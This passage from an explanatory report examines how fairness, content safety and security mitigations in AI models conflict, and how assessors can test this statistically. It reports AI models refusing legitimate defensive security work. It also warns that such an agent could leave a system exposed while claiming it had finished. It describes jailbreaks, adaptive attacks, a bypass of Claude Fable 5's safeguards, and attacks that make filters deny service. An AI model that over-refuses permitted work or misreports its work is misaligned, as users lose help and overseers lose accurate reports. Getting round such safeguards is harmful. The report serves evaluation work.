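The Gemini case is weaker evidence that reducing bias causes over-refusal. Google described the excessive caution as a separate problem and published no refusal rates from before and after the diversity tuning. Google also did not report that the tuning had made Gemini easier to attack or more willing to help with harmful acts.

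### Grok's antisemitic posts

In June 2025, Elon Musk complained that Grok, the chatbot his company xAI runs on the social network X, was repeating the views of established media. xAI later told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Shortly afterwards, in July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI then deleted the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

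However, in its later apology, xAI blamed a different change. It said an update to the software around the model had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of the posts it was answering. According to xAI, this led Grok to repeat extremist views from users' posts.

Several instructions had changed within days, so the public record doesn't establish which of them caused the posts. The changes also targeted a perceived political slant rather than unequal treatment of groups, so they were not debiasing in the sense used here. The Grok incident is therefore poor evidence that making a model fairer makes it less safe.

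The Grok case shows that changing a few sentences of instructions can cause a serious content safety failure without any retraining. If xAI's explanation is right, there was also a security weakness, because other people's posts could lead the chatbot to break its own rules. Testing the new instructions only on neutral political questions could have missed this. A better test would also have included hostile posts for Grok to answer.

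## Does stronger refusal make a model more secure?

Stronger refusal can stop some attackers from getting harmful material out of a model, but it does little to prevent data leaks and can deny help to people who defend computer systems. "Stronger" can mean that a model declines more plainly harmful requests, or that it keeps declining them when an attacker uses a jailbreak. Both are separate from availability, which means still answering harmless requests.

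*aiXamine* measured all three. Researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute ran 46 tests on 121 models and combined the results into nine scores from 0 to 100. A higher score is always better, so a high over-refusal score means a model answers more harmless requests. The companies' own filters stayed on, so the scores for commercial models apply to the whole system.

| Model | Declining harmful requests | Resisting jailbreaks | Answering harmless requests |
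|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.3 | 70.5 | 67.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5 | 51.4 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 95.6 | 90.2 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.1 | 47.8 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 85.6 | 99.5 | 79.6 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did well on plainly harmful requests but resisted only about half of the jailbreaks. Qwen3.5 resisted almost all of them. Its lower score in the first column comes from two tests that use toxicity filters, and it scored at least 98.8 on the other seven. Newer models have replaced all of these models, but the table shows why an assessor should not use one score in place of another.

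### What a correlation across models can show

Models that answered more harmless requests tended to resist fewer jailbreaks (correlation −0.39, 95% confidence interval −0.54 to −0.20). They also tended to decline fewer harmful requests (correlation −0.22, 95% confidence interval −0.40 to −0.02). A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that goes along with the other, which is about 15% for jailbreaks and 5% for harmful requests.

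*aiXamine* calls this relationship a "safety tax" that forces companies to choose between protection and usefulness. But the correlation compares different models from different companies, so it cannot show what happens to one model when its developer adds a mitigation. A cautious company might train its model against jailbreaks and also tell it to avoid sensitive topics. The model would then resist attacks and over-refuse, even if the jailbreak training caused none of the over-refusal. Measuring a mitigation's effect requires testing the same model before and after the change, as CrossRiskEval did.

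Two companies' newer models resisted jailbreaks better than their earlier ones, but only one also scored higher for answering harmless requests. From Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Haiku 4.5, jailbreak resistance rose by 28 points and the score for answering harmless requests rose by 15. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, resistance rose by 39 points and the harmless-request score fell by 6.5. Much else changed between these models, so neither pair isolates the effect of a mitigation, but the Claude models show that a developer can improve both scores.

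The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow. Five of the 20 best models overall are closer to one observation than to five, because they belong to the Qwen3.5 family and have nearly identical scores, from 98.6 to 99.5 for jailbreaks and from 78.4 to 79.6 for harmless requests.

Refusal is even less related to data leaks. The correlations between privacy and the other eight scores had an average strength of only 0.13, and six of the eight were not significant. The main exception was a positive correlation of 0.38 between privacy and declining harmful requests. GPT-5 mini scored 94.9 for declining direct requests for personal information but only 11.5 for withholding real email addresses from the Enron collection. As in CrossRiskEval, testing only direct requests would have missed the leak, although the model may have guessed some of the addresses.

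### Strong against one attack, weak against another

*aiXamine* used two sets of fixed jailbreaks and one adaptive attack, which changes in response to the model's answers. The small "fast" version of Grok 4 scored 96.8 and 99.7 on the fixed sets and 23 on the adaptive attack. Gemini 3 Flash scored 94.9, 96.2 and 20. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored at least 96 on all three.

The tests also divide attacks into narrower types. On average, a model scored 47 points higher on the type it resisted best than on the type it resisted worst, the widest gap among the nine scores. For plainly harmful requests, the gap between topics was only 17 points. A developer who trains a model against one reported jailbreak may therefore fix that weakness but leave the model almost as easy to attack in other ways.

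The researchers compare this to overfitting, with models learning to refuse requests that look like those in their safety training. The results fit that explanation, but testing only a model's answers cannot confirm it.

Robustness can also fall sharply while over-refusal hardly changes. This happened in one comparison involving distillation, in which developers train a model to imitate a stronger one. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on text from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

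| Score | Original | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying slightly altered text | 56.9 | 2.6 |
| Classifying text in unusual styles | 79.4 | 10.0 |
| Declining harmful requests | 96.6 | 73.4 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 55.4 | 43.9 |
| Answering harmless requests | 90.3 | 89.2 |

The study's most striking result, the fall from 56.9 to 2.6, comes from tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive after someone has changed a few words, not from jailbreaks. Jailbreak resistance fell by 11.5 points. The distilled model declined fewer harmful requests without answering more harmless ones.

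The researchers blame the way this kind of distillation works. For each prompt, training minimises

loss = −log P(stronger model's answer | prompt)

The loss is smallest when the model being trained is fully confident in the answer. This training never corrects the model's own mistakes, so the model becomes overconfident, and a small change in the input can flip its answer. Another distillation method, which does correct the model's own answers, reduced the same Llama model's robustness only moderately.

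A simpler explanation is that the distilled Llama model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The classification tasks have two or three possible answers, so guessing would score roughly 33 to 50, far above the model's 2.6. The tests cut off answers at 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), and models trained to imitate R1 tend to reason at length before answering. R1 distillation did not always have this effect, as a distilled version of Qwen3 8B scored 65.6. Testing the distilled Llama model on the unaltered text would show whether the alterations caused its low score.

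### Using a filter to deny service

An attacker who can trigger false positives can deny service to legitimate users without breaking into the model or producing anything harmful.

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) tested attacks that make safeguards refuse harmless requests. In their most effective test on Llama Guard 3, the filter blocked over 97% of these requests. In another test, a corrupted ChatGPT model refused 78%. The attacks are harder to carry out than an ordinary jailbreak because they require some access to the user's software or to the model's training. The 97% result also required knowledge of the filter's internal workings. Newer filters may respond differently.

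Ordinary over-refusal tests would miss this weakness because they use harmless messages that nobody has tampered with. A filter could wrongly block one harmless message in a thousand in normal use and nearly all of them under attack. Making the filter stricter would not help and could make false positives easier to trigger. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model would limit the damage, since users would still get an answer.

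### When defenders get refused

People who protect computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

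The models refused most often in some of the most important work. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading activity logs. These rates include vague or evasive answers. The team identified refusals by matching phrases, so some of those counted may be ordinary cautious advice.

Requests that used words such as "exploit" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. The paper describes the two sets as equivalent in meaning, but they were different real requests rather than matched pairs, so the ones with attack vocabulary may also have been more sensitive. A classifier that predicted refusal from only attack terms and claims of permission did little better than chance, while one that used the request's overall meaning did well.

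Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make the models refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded requests to remove the statement, the rate fell to 13.7%. However, they describe rewording requests that the models had already refused, and some of those might have succeeded on a second try without rewording. The highest rate in the study, 50% for requests with both attack terms and a claim of permission, is especially uncertain because the published percentages imply that it rests on only about ten requests.

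A model has good reason to distrust claims of permission, since attackers can make them too. But an AI agent working for a defender will often have instructions that say it has permission, and it may not be able to rephrase a refused request. Campbell and colleagues warn that such an agent could leave a system exposed while reporting that it had finished the job.

They also argue that refusals give attackers an advantage, because attackers can switch to models without safeguards. Whether that is true depends on how good those other models are. Refusing mainly hinders defenders if a freely available model can do the same job, but it also hinders attackers if only the protected model can.

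### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

This question became important in June 2026, when Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it had set Fable's safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

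Three days later, the US government placed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government reasoned that foreign adversaries could too, as CyberScoop reported. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on July 1, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

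Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a newly trained classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. The security fix therefore increased over-refusal, but Anthropic did not say by how much, so nobody outside the company can judge the size of the trade-off.

The security benefit may have been small. According to Anthropic, several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable finding, and every model it tested could produce the report's one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting the bypass as minor. It also says US government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

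Anthropic also explains why it blocks some requests that it expects to be harmless. It sets its classifiers to react well before a request becomes dangerous, and calls the zone in between a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only material in this zone. A wider margin therefore makes the system more secure, but it also means that more legitimate requests are refused. Anthropic made the margin for Fable much wider than for any earlier model.

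Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed every other use by weeks or months. In August, the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. The number of biology requests that went to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

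That improvement shows that a better classifier didn't need to block much of what the original blocked. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no attack success rates from before and after, so the change may also have made the model somewhat less secure. Fable still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which made it unusable for professional biology research. The November version, Claude Fable 5.2, also redirects many security and biology queries.

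### Who gets verified access?

A model cannot tell from a message whether the sender has permission to test a system. Companies can check this outside the conversation and give approved users a less restricted service. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes a possible scheme in which a defender applies and the developer checks the organisation's legal status and security practices, and perhaps the backgrounds of individual staff. The paper suggests that an independent body might do these checks better, partly because an applicant could be the developer's competitor.

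OpenAI and Anthropic now run their own access schemes. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards. Approved defenders meet fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware, and a smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks on test systems. OpenAI trained this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, not to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the same abilities can serve different users under different rules.

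Verification brings its own security risk, since an attacker who stole a verified user's account would gain that user's privileges. OpenAI therefore requires phishing-resistant account protection. Anthropic has given members of its lowest tier until December 15, 2026 to adopt such protection.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, also has three tiers. The page gives several grounds on which an organisation might not qualify:

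- Its main business is not defensive security.
- Anthropic cannot confirm who it is or what it does.
- It works in a country or legal setting where someone could divert the technology or force it to share access.
- It mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, in which case Anthropic is more cautious.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation for the highest tier. Individuals can join only the lowest tier, and only on a paid plan. Anthropic warns that even after approval, its filters may block work that a user's tier allows.

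The restriction on individuals could affect people who maintain widely used software. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic notes that volunteers often maintain open-source projects and may lack the resources to defend them. A volunteer who applies alone cannot get the same access as a company's security team. Anthropic is offering $35 million in credits to organisations that help such projects. It is also putting Mythos into security products that give users a finished result, such as a suggested fix, but don't let them instruct the model directly.

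These rules show who is likely to be left out, but not how many. Neither company's description of its scheme gives the number of rejected applicants or breaks them down by country or type of organisation. An assessor would need those figures to tell whether verification replaces one kind of unequal treatment with another.

### Can a system refuse less and still resist attacks?

In 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a form of training that focuses on whether the answer is safe and not only on whether the request looks harmful. The model gives as much help as it safely can instead of refusing outright. In an example from OpenAI's description of trusted access, a user asks for code that exploits a published vulnerability. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 declines to write it but offers to check which software versions are affected and to help look for signs of an attack. With trusted access,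 the model writes the code.

The partial answer is more useful than a bare refusal. But a defender who needs to prove that a repair works still doesn't get the code, and a test like the one by Campbell and colleagues might count the answer as a refusal. OpenAI gives the example but no rates, so it doesn't show how often safe completions help legitimate users or whether attackers can exploit them.

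Anthropic has published more figures for its constitutional classifiers, which are guard classifiers trained on artificial examples made from written rules. They are mainly meant to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares two generations of the system.

| | First generation | Second generation |
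|---|---|---|
| Attack results | 4.4% of jailbreaks succeeded, down from 86% without the classifiers | One serious vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts |
| Harmless requests refused because of the classifiers | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the new system, reports that refusals and computing requirements limited practical use of the first generation. Testers also found that it could miss attacks in which the question and the answer each looked harmless alone. Anthropic replaced the separate filters for questions and answers with one that reads both together. This more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks by human testers, but required 50% more computing power.

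To reduce that burden, Anthropic added a first check that takes little compute and scans the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. Only suspicious exchanges go on to the more accurate classifiers, so the first check can be oversensitive without users noticing. If it flagged 5% of harmless exchanges and the later classifiers wrongly blocked 1% of those, the system would refuse 0.05% of harmless exchanges. The design's weakness is that an attack the first check misses never reaches the more accurate classifiers.

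The fall in refusals is good evidence that a stricter filter does not have to block more harmless messages. The attack figures are harder to compare, because one is a success rate and the other counts serious vulnerabilities found during 1,700 hours of human testing. The new system has no known universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. But Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. An attack that worked on seven would not have counted, although it could still be dangerous.

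An average refusal rate can also hide frequent refusals for a few users. The 0.05% comes from one month of use of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most of that use probably had nothing to do with weapons or biology. If one harmless request in a thousand were about virology and the classifiers blocked half of those, the overall rate would still be 0.05%, but virologists would find the model hard to use for their work. The refusal rate among people who work in a restricted field is therefore a better measure of how much the classifiers hinder them.

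## How should an assessor test for a conflict?

An assessor should test fairness, content safety and security before and after a mitigation, because testing only the targeted risk cannot reveal a conflict. Both rounds should use the same prompts and settings, and the assessor should check that any change is larger than the model's ordinary variation.

### What counts as evidence

One successful attack can establish a security finding. If a tester gets a shop's chatbot to reveal a customer's card number, that is a leak even if many other attempts failed. *aiXamine* likewise counts an attack as successful if it produces any output that breaks the rule being tested.

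A fairness finding usually needs a difference in rates. A model that refuses a harmless question about a North Korean tenant might also refuse the same question about an American. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) points out that the disparity lies between two sets of responses, so no single response can show it. A single response can sometimes be enough, for example when a model says it is rejecting a job applicant because of her race.

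A content safety finding can rest on a single output or on a rate. One set of working instructions for a weapon is enough, but an assessor needs a rate to show that a model insults its users too often.

Testing for a conflict requires comparing the model before and after the mitigation. An attack that works on the mitigated model proves a weakness, but the same attack might have worked before, so the tester has to try it on the original model too, with equal effort.

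### The test, step by step

1. Freeze a baseline. Keep a copy of the model, record its version, instructions, settings and filters, and run all the tests on it twice.
2. Apply one mitigation and confirm that it reduces the risk it targets.
3. Rerun the tests for fairness, content safety and security, along with a test of general usefulness.
4. Repeat the tests with different random seeds. If possible, also train the mitigation again from the same baseline.
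5. Give another copy of the baseline the same amount of training on harmless, unrelated material, and test that copy as a control.
6. Break the results down by group, including the refusals.
7. Test the combined system with its filters on and off.
8. Repeat the tests for each later update, in the order in which the updates ship.

Running the baseline twice shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this for 40 configurations of two small models. On questions about whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task needs, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Results for the same unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers. A 3-point rise on this test after a mitigation would therefore be weak evidence that the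 mitigation caused it.

The control separates the effect of the mitigation from the effect of retraining, as the mathematics training did in CrossRiskEval. Kaplan deliberately degraded a model by training it on harmful medical advice, and its refusals of harmful requests fell from 87% to 62%. A control trained on correct medical advice refused 79%, so retraining alone may account for about a third of the drop. But the test had only 35 requests, so the control's 8-point fall could be chance.

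An average over all the tests can hide a conflict. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of them clearly did. Testing a model in only one setting can also hide a conflict. After training on data that was 75% harmful, a model that reasoned before answering looked no different from the control. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. If users can use both settings, the assessor should test both.

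Assessors also need to test the model with and without its filters. Suppose a mitigation raises the share of harmful answers from 2% to 6%, and a filter blocks 90% of them. Users see a rise from 0.2% to 0.6%, but an attacker who gets past the filter sees the full rise from 2% to 6%. Testing only without the filter would miss the harmless messages that the filter blocks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, recommends recording whether safeguards were on and why. Outside assessors often cannot switch safeguards off and have to ask the developer for access.

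The order of updates matters because a mitigation can behave differently on a model that already has another one. In ConflictEval, unlearning private data partly reversed the small Llama model's refusal training. But when Meng and colleagues applied the same unlearning method after adversarial training, the share of harmful answers fell from 29.5% to 25.9%. An assessor should therefore test an update on the version of the model it will modify.

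### How many prompts does a comparison need?

Suppose a system refuses 3% of harmless prompts from one group and 5% from another. The assessor wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. Kaplan explains that the smallest detectable difference is then 2.8 standard errors. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the false-alarm limit and 0.84 for the power.

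With n prompts per group and refusal rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to the gap of 0.02 and solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.02² = 7.84 × 0.0766 / 0.0004 ≈ 1,500

The assessor needs about 1,500 independent prompts per group, or 3,000 in all. Raising the power to 90% takes about 2,000 per group.

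Showing that a mitigation caused the gap takes more prompts than showing that the gap exists. If both groups had a refusal rate of 3% before the mitigation and one rose to 5%, the comparison involves four rates, each with its own error. The same method then gives about 2,600 prompts per group for each version of the model. Using the same prompts before and after the mitigation usually reduces this number, because differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for such comparisons and for planning an evaluation.

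By the same calculation, testing without filters takes fewer prompts. Detecting the rise in harmful answers from 2% to 6% without the filter takes about 370 prompts per version, compared with about 3,900 to detect the rise from 0.2% to 0.6% with the filter on.

Small tests can detect only large changes. With 35 harmful requests, Kaplan could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the comparison.

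Each extra category tested adds another chance of a false alarm. With nine independent measures and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, even if the mitigation changed nothing. An assessor can choose the main comparisons in advance or set a lower rate for each test, such as 5% divided by nine. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, calculates confidence intervals and significance tests and can correct for comparisons among many models.

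Official guidance covers much of the statistics needed to test for a conflict, but not the whole test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends calculating the number of test items in advance, running several trials per item and reporting uncertainty, but its guide leaves out red teaming and refusal testing, which a conflict test needs. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026, introduces a draft US guide that is also limited to automated benchmarks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a related NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), shows how to estimate each question's difficulty and separate the sources of variation in the results.

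### What does a clean result rule out?

If a model passes 300 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. With a failure rate of p, the chance of 300 passes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time comes from

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. If no trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials.

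The usual formula for error bars gives a standard error of zero when a test finds no failures, as if the result were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

A real change can also go undetected when a test finds "no significant change", so Kaplan reports how large that change could be. In one comparison the measured change was 0.0 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.3 to 2.6. An assessor who reports that a mitigation had no side effects should give a range like this.

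### Attackers and near-duplicate prompts

Both calculations assume that the prompts are independent and resemble those the system will receive in use. This assumption fails for adaptive attackers, who learn from each failure and change the next attempt. Even an attacker who learned nothing and succeeded 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. An attacker who learns will usually need fewer. A clean result on 300 fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that a system will resist an adaptive attacker. The fast version of Grok 4, for example, resisted nearly all fixed jailbreaks but few adaptive ones.

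For adaptive attacks, the assessor should give testers the same time and number of attempts on the baseline and mitigated versions, then compare how much effort a success takes on each. Reusing only the attacks that worked on the baseline would overstate the mitigation's effect, because testers had tuned those attacks to the baseline. Testers also get better with practice, so half of them should start with the mitigated version.

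Near-duplicate prompts make a test look larger than it is. If a model refuses a question, it will probably refuse a paraphrase of it too. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of prompts in each set of related prompts, and ρ measures how similar the results within a set are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If an assessor writes 250 questions in six wordings each, making 1,500 prompts, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5. The test then gives only about as much information as 430 independent prompts. Writing 1,500 different questions would give a much more precise result.

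Asking the same question several times has the same problem. According to *evalci*, standard errors that allow for repeated answers can be more than three times as large as those usually reported. Running 300 prompts with five different seeds therefore makes each prompt's result more precise, but the sample is still 300 prompts, not 1,500.

### When an automated judge hides a conflict

Most large tests rely on automated judges, usually language models that label another model's responses. A judge that scores every refusal as a success, as one CrossRiskEval fairness measure did, can hide new refusals that mostly affect one group.

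Kashif and colleagues showed how this can happen. They asked three small models questions about Americans and North Koreans with current or past mental health conditions, such as how the model would feel about renting them a room. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused any, rejecting 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In a second set of prompts, which asked what action to take, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

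Many bias tests discard refusals before scoring, which would have removed this gap from the results. The researchers tried seven automated scoring methods with the refusals included, and none identified the gap. On one word list, with refusals discarded, the responses about North Koreans scored 2.16 times as high for bias as those about Americans. Including the refusals lowered this ratio to 1.95, because polite refusals contain few biased words. On another list, including them raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18, but only because the list contained the word "can", which the software found in "can't".

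Refusals are also easy to miscount. The team's original search for phrases such as "I can't" missed 20 refusals written with a curly apostrophe, all of them about North Koreans. The error made Llama appear to refuse prompts about North Koreans 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans in the second set, when the correct figure was 1.76. Only one small model refused, so the study cannot show how common such gaps are, but the scoring problem would affect tests of any model that refuses prompts about some groups more often than others.

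The solution is to label what the model did before judging whether it was right:

| Response | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Success | Over-refusal |
| Partial answer or answer with a disclaimer | Check the content for harm | Record separately and check for bias |
| Full answer | Failure | Success, then check for bias |
| No usable answer | Record separately | Record separately |

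The assessor can then compare each row across groups and versions. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates by group beside the bias in completed answers, with a separate category for answers that open with a disclaimer. In their first set, the models began 28 of 160 answers about Americans by saying they were AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Disclaimers and refusals therefore mainly affected different groups.

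An assessor can also write prompts that models don't refuse. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this for models that read images, including GPT-5, and got no refusals in a sample of 300 prompts. These prompts make it easier to compare the content of answers, but they can't be used to detect unequal refusal.

Judges also make ordinary mistakes. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a judge often failed to recognise implicit refusals such as "it is unknown". If an assessor knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, the measured failure rate can be corrected:

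true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers (its true positive rate) and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, the judge will flag 2.88% of all answers, and most of those flags will be wrong. Correcting the flagged share for both rates gives the true rate: (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the judge's true and false positive rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set of judge labels.

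Kaplan argues that a judge's errors largely cancel out in a before-and-after comparison if the judge makes the same errors on both versions. But a mitigation can change how a model writes. If the model starts giving partial help instead of blunt refusals, the judge may make different errors on the new version, which could create a false conflict or hide a real one. People should therefore check a sample of the labels from each version and each group. Kaplan's own check was limited, since a person labelled only 20 of the 60 replies in the main sample, while an AI assistant labelled all 60.

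### What the Amulet library can test

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) introduced a free Python library for measuring how mitigating one risk affects another. The paper reviewed 11 earlier libraries and found none that covered security, privacy and fairness together. Amulet covers eight risks: evasion, data poisoning, model theft, four kinds of privacy attack and unequal treatment of groups. For most of these, it includes an attack, a mitigation and measures of the result in a common format. An assessor can, for example, train a classifier with a privacy mitigation and then run a poisoning attack on it.

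The researchers tested this combination, with differential privacy as the mitigation and corrupted training data as the attack, on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With 67 corrupted records out of 67,349, the stricter privacy setting cut the attack success rate from 98.9% to 2.0%, but accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points. With 3,367 corrupted records, the attack still succeeded 98.6% of the time. Differential privacy limits the influence of each record, but not the combined influence of thousands of similar records. A test with only one amount of corrupted data could have suggested either a strong synergy or no effect, depending on the amount.

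Another of their experiments shows why the procedure needs a test of usefulness. On a set of face photographs, stronger adversarial training seemed to make a model easier to steal. An attacker's copy matched the original's answers 88% of the time with the weakest training and almost 100% with the strongest. But the original's accuracy fell from 81% to 66%, so it may have been giving nearly the same answer for every face, which is easy to copy.

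Amulet cannot yet combine two mitigations that both act during training, such as adversarial training and differential privacy. It also has no module for content safety, and Waheed and colleagues tested a language model only as a classifier. An assessor could use Amulet for a guard classifier or a loan model, but would need other tools to test a chatbot for harmful answers, over-refusal or jailbreaks.

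## What do laws, standards and public bodies require when the three conflict?

Neither the main US framework for AI risks nor the EU's AI Act ranks fairness, content safety and security against one another. Both leave organisations to weigh the risks themselves and justify their choices. Discrimination law is stricter, because it forbids some unequal treatment even when that treatment improves security.

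### The US framework

NIST, the US government's standards agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, lists the qualities of a trustworthy AI system, including safety, security, privacy and fairness. Improving one of these can weaken another. For example, when data is scarce, methods that protect privacy can make a model less accurate, which can affect fairness. Suleymanov and colleagues found this effect with differential privacy.

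Measurement can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is. But according to NIST, it cannot determine what to do, because that depends on "the values at play in the relevant context". The organisation should make the choice openly and be able to justify it. NIST's companion Playbook and guidance from Amazon Web Services cover how to record the choice.

NIST does set one priority by calling for the most urgent attention to safety risks that could cause serious injury or death. It defines a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment, so many content safety findings, such as a chatbot insulting its users, fall outside this priority. The priority would cover a security weakness that let an attacker change a patient's drug dose, or a fairness finding that a medical model misses a deadly disease more often in women.

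NIST also says that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, and gives "highly secure but unfair systems" as an example of what to avoid. However, it leaves the thresholds to human judgement, so a company could follow the framework and still release a system that an outside assessor would call unfair.

NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to a notice on the document, the White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The notice does not mention bias or discrimination, so it is unclear how much of the material on fairness will remain. NIST is developing its security guidance separately. Its draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), released in November, classifies attacks on AI agents and the mitigations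 for them, and is open for comment until December 18.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's strictest rules for lawful systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. These include systems used for hiring or lending, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Article 9 covers risk management, Article 10 covers data and bias, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

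Articles 10 and 15 create duties that can conflict. Under Article 10, the provider (usually the developer) must examine its data for biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. Under Article 15, the system must resist attacks such as poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and attempts to extract confidential information. The COMPAS experiments showed that a strict fairness constraint can make poisoning more damaging.

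Article 9 requires the provider to consider how the requirements interact when choosing mitigations, and to seek "an appropriate balance". The Act does not define that balance, but the remaining risk from each hazard must be acceptable, and so must the overall remaining risk. A provider therefore cannot offset an unacceptable fairness risk with a large improvement in security, even if the total risk has fallen.

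The provider makes the first judgement about what is acceptable, which gives it a lot of discretion. An earlier version of the Act would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible. The final version requires this only as far as is technically feasible through design and development.

Providers must also test against measures and thresholds they have set in advance. This matters for fairness because the choice of measure can decide the result, as with refusals in CrossRiskEval, and a provider choosing afterwards could pick the measure that makes its model look best. Before-and-after tests of both bias and security would be stronger evidence that the provider had considered how the two interact than separate tests of each.

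Article 15 has its own fairness rule, which requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs become new inputs. For example, a hiring system might reject too many women and then learn from those decisions.

### Which of these duties apply in December 2026?

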